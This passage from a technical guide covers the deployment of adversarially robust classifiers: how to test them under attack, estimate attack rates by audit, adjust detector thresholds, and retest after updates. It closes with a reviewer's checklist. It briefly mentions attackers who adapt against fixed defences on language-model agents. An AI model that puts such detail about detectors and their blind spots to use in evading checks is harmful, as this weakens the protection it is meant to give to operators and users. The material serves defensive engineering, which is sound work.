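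Results for each class need even more data. With 1,000 attacked inputs spread evenly over ten classes, the margin of error for a class with accuracy near 50% is about 10 points. The builder should collect extra examples of the classes that attackers would target.

The loss of accuracy can also differ between groups of users, because a detector's false alarms may fall mainly on a few of them. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary images overall, but 25% of ordinary images from the 10% of users with old cameras. If every flagged image goes to the robust ResNet-18 from the earlier examples, those users lose about 2.9 points of clean accuracy, while everyone else loses about 0.3. The overall loss of about 0.6 points would not show this difference.

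The tests should also go beyond the stated attack radius, since real attackers don't have to stay within it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of network intrusions. One neural network detected at least 90.9% of attacks at a radius of 0.2, but only 22.0% at 0.5 under a gradient attack. An attack that only queried the model reduced this to 18.7%, so even 22.0% overstated its robustness. Detection rates for detectors based on decision trees hardly changed. Testing only up to 0.2 would have shown much less difference between the two designs.

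A plot of accuracy against attack strength makes such a drop easy to see, and *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists these plots among the widely used measures of robustness. The tester should also include other types of change. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted the worst result for each model, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

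A system fails if its answers arrive too late, even if they are accurate. The report should therefore also include the slowest 1% of response times and the compute used per input, both in normal use and under an attack designed to overload the model that needs more compute.

### Estimating the attack share by audit

The share of inputs that are attacks, p, determines whether a balance between clean and robust accuracy is worthwhile. The most direct way to estimate p is a random audit, in which staff examine randomly chosen inputs and count the attacks. If they find none in n inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n, because the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3.

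If an audit of 3,000 inputs finds no attacks, the upper limit on p is therefore about 0.1%. At a minute per input, the audit takes 50 hours. For the ResNet-18 pair, the break-even share is 0.29% when an error on an attacked input counts 100 times as much as an ordinary error. The upper limit is below that share, so the standard model would be the better choice. This would still be true if the audit found three attacks, because the upper limit would be about 0.26%. With four attacks, the limit would be about 0.31%, and the audit would no longer determine which model is better.

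Audits are much less useful when rare attacks do enormous harm. Given the assumed costs, the jailbreak safeguards in the previous section were worthwhile if attacks made up more than about five requests in a million. To rule out that share, the builder would have to audit about 600,000 requests and find no attacks. The builder has to rely on the possible harm and the attackers' motives instead.

The timing of audits matters because attacks often come in bursts. Suppose attacks make up 3% of inputs on one day of a month and are absent on the others, for an average of 0.1%. A team that audits 3,000 inputs on one randomly chosen day has a 97% chance of missing the burst, compared with about 5% for a team that audits 100 inputs every day. The average is also misleading, because the share of attacks on the bad day was ten times the break-even point.

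Auditors may not recognise an attack, since a change of 8/255 can look like ordinary graininess. If they recognise only 30% of attacks, 3,000 apparently clean inputs limit p to about 0.33% instead of 0.1%, and the higher limit is no longer below the break-even share. The team can estimate the recognition rate by secretly adding known attacks to the audit. It should also compare both models' answers and save the exact inputs, because compressing an image can remove the evidence. The audits must include some inputs that the detector didn't flag, or they will miss the attacks that evade it.

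### Changing the balance in use

A blend's mixing weight, α, and a detector's threshold are easy to change, which is useful but also makes mistakes easy. Operators should choose only from settings that have passed the full test. Values between two tested settings may not be safe, since Ponte and colleagues found that their malware scanner was most robust at middle thresholds.

It makes sense to let one person on duty switch to a stricter setting but require a second person's approval to relax it. The system should record each change, the reason and the person responsible. For a blend, it should also reject any α below the tested minimum, whoever requests it.

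The best trigger for a stricter setting is a confirmed attack or an audit that finds that p is above the break-even point. Detector alarm counts are a weaker signal, because false alarms hide small increases in attacks. Suppose a service receives 20,000 inputs an hour, and its detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacks. It raises about 1,000 alarms an hour, and this count normally varies by about 60 either way. A rise in attacks from 0.1% to 1% of inputs adds about 150 alarms an hour, which should prompt an investigation.

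Attackers might deliberately trigger a stricter setting to make the service worse, because stricter settings cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Switching entirely to the robust ResNet-18 adds 117,500 mistakes per million ordinary inputs. Each switch to a stricter setting should therefore expire after a fixed time unless someone renews it.

Before returning to the normal setting, the team should audit enough recent inputs to show that p is below the break-even point again. For a limit of 0.29%, this takes about 1,030 inputs with no attacks among them. That would take more than ten days at 100 audits a day, so the team needs extra auditors during an incident. Attackers may have stopped only because the stricter setting worked, so the team should keep auditing at the higher rate for a while after relaxing the setting.

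People should review decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, especially when the standard and robust models disagree. They can rarely review every disagreement. The two ResNet-18 models' clean accuracies differ by 11.75 percentage points, so the models must disagree on at least 11.75% of ordinary inputs. A bank might review disagreements only for large payments. It should also review some payments on which the models agree, because an attack can fool both. If the review queue is full, large payments should wait until someone can review them.

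### Retesting after an update

Updating one model can undo the tuning of the whole system. For example, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) learns how signals in one layer of a classifier normally relate to those in another, then sets its threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs. To flag about 1% of ordinary inputs, given 999 for calibration, it uses the 990th-lowest score as the threshold. A new classifier produces different signals, so the old threshold may flag far too many inputs or hardly any. The builder has to retrain the detector, then recalibrate the threshold on inputs not used in the retraining.

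| Update | Work needed before release |
|---|---|
| New standard model in a blend | Measure clean accuracy and repeat the attacks |
| New or rescaled robust model in a blend | Measure its confidence margins, choose α again and repeat the attacks |
| New model whose internal signals a detector uses | Retrain the detector, reset its threshold and attack the complete system |
| New detector or threshold | Measure false alarms by user group and repeat the attacks |
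| New first model in a cascade | Reset the thresholds, then test accuracy and capacity under attack |

The attacks need updating too. Athalye and colleagues point out that when a defence changes, an adaptive attack has to take account of the new version. Rerunning saved attack images can quickly reveal an obvious fault, but those images targeted the old system.

Even a system that never changes needs regular tests. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes how attackers on language-model agents learn from each failed attempt while a fixed defence stays the same. A learned mixing network has a similar weakness, since the robustness Bai and colleagues showed for theirs was against the types of attack it was trained on. A new type of attack should therefore prompt a retest.

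### Why companies often skip this work

Many companies have nobody to do this work. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023). Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored models for adversarial attacks. Nearly half hadn't heard of the subject.

Besides the lack of knowledge, there was usually no defined responsibility for protecting models, and several participants assumed it belonged to a security team they never worked with. Teams that collected data often didn't know how the modelling team would use it. Some participants would accept lower accuracy if the threat were serious, but others, especially in finance, would not. One participant thought attackers would need access to the company's internal systems, although the company offered its models through a public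 interface.

The interviewees were freelancers recruited through one website, so the numbers don't show how common these problems are. But the problems are plausible, and practitioners also reported major robustness problems and gaps in existing tools in a newer survey, published in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a standard set of checks that send their results to other software as web status codes, so that a payment program, for example, could hold a transaction when a detector flags its input.

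A company should make one person responsible for the whole system, including the connections between its parts, and give that person authority to delay a release. Otherwise, the modelling team may test only the models and the security team only the servers, leaving nobody to test the router.

### A reviewer's checklist

| Ask for | Do not approve the release if |
|---|---|
| A threat model and attack radius | They don't describe a plausible attacker in this application |
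| One program that runs the complete system | The tests leave out the detector, router or limits |
| Attacks designed for this version | The tester only reused standard or saved attacks |
| Checks for hidden gradients | Any warning sign remains unexplained |
| A planted-weakness test, in both versions if there is a detector | The attack misses most of the planted examples |
| Clean and robust accuracy with intervals | The lower end of either interval is below the required minimum |
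| Results by class and user group | An important group is too small to judge or does much worse |
| A plot of accuracy beyond the attack radius | Accuracy collapses just outside it and no other safeguard helps |
| Delay and cost under attack | The system misses its deadline or exceeds its capacity |
| An estimate of p and how auditors obtained it | The choice of model depends on a share the audit couldn't rule out |
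| Tested settings, triggers and a way back to normal | One person can weaken the protection alone |
| A retest plan and a named owner | An update can go live with the old thresholds |
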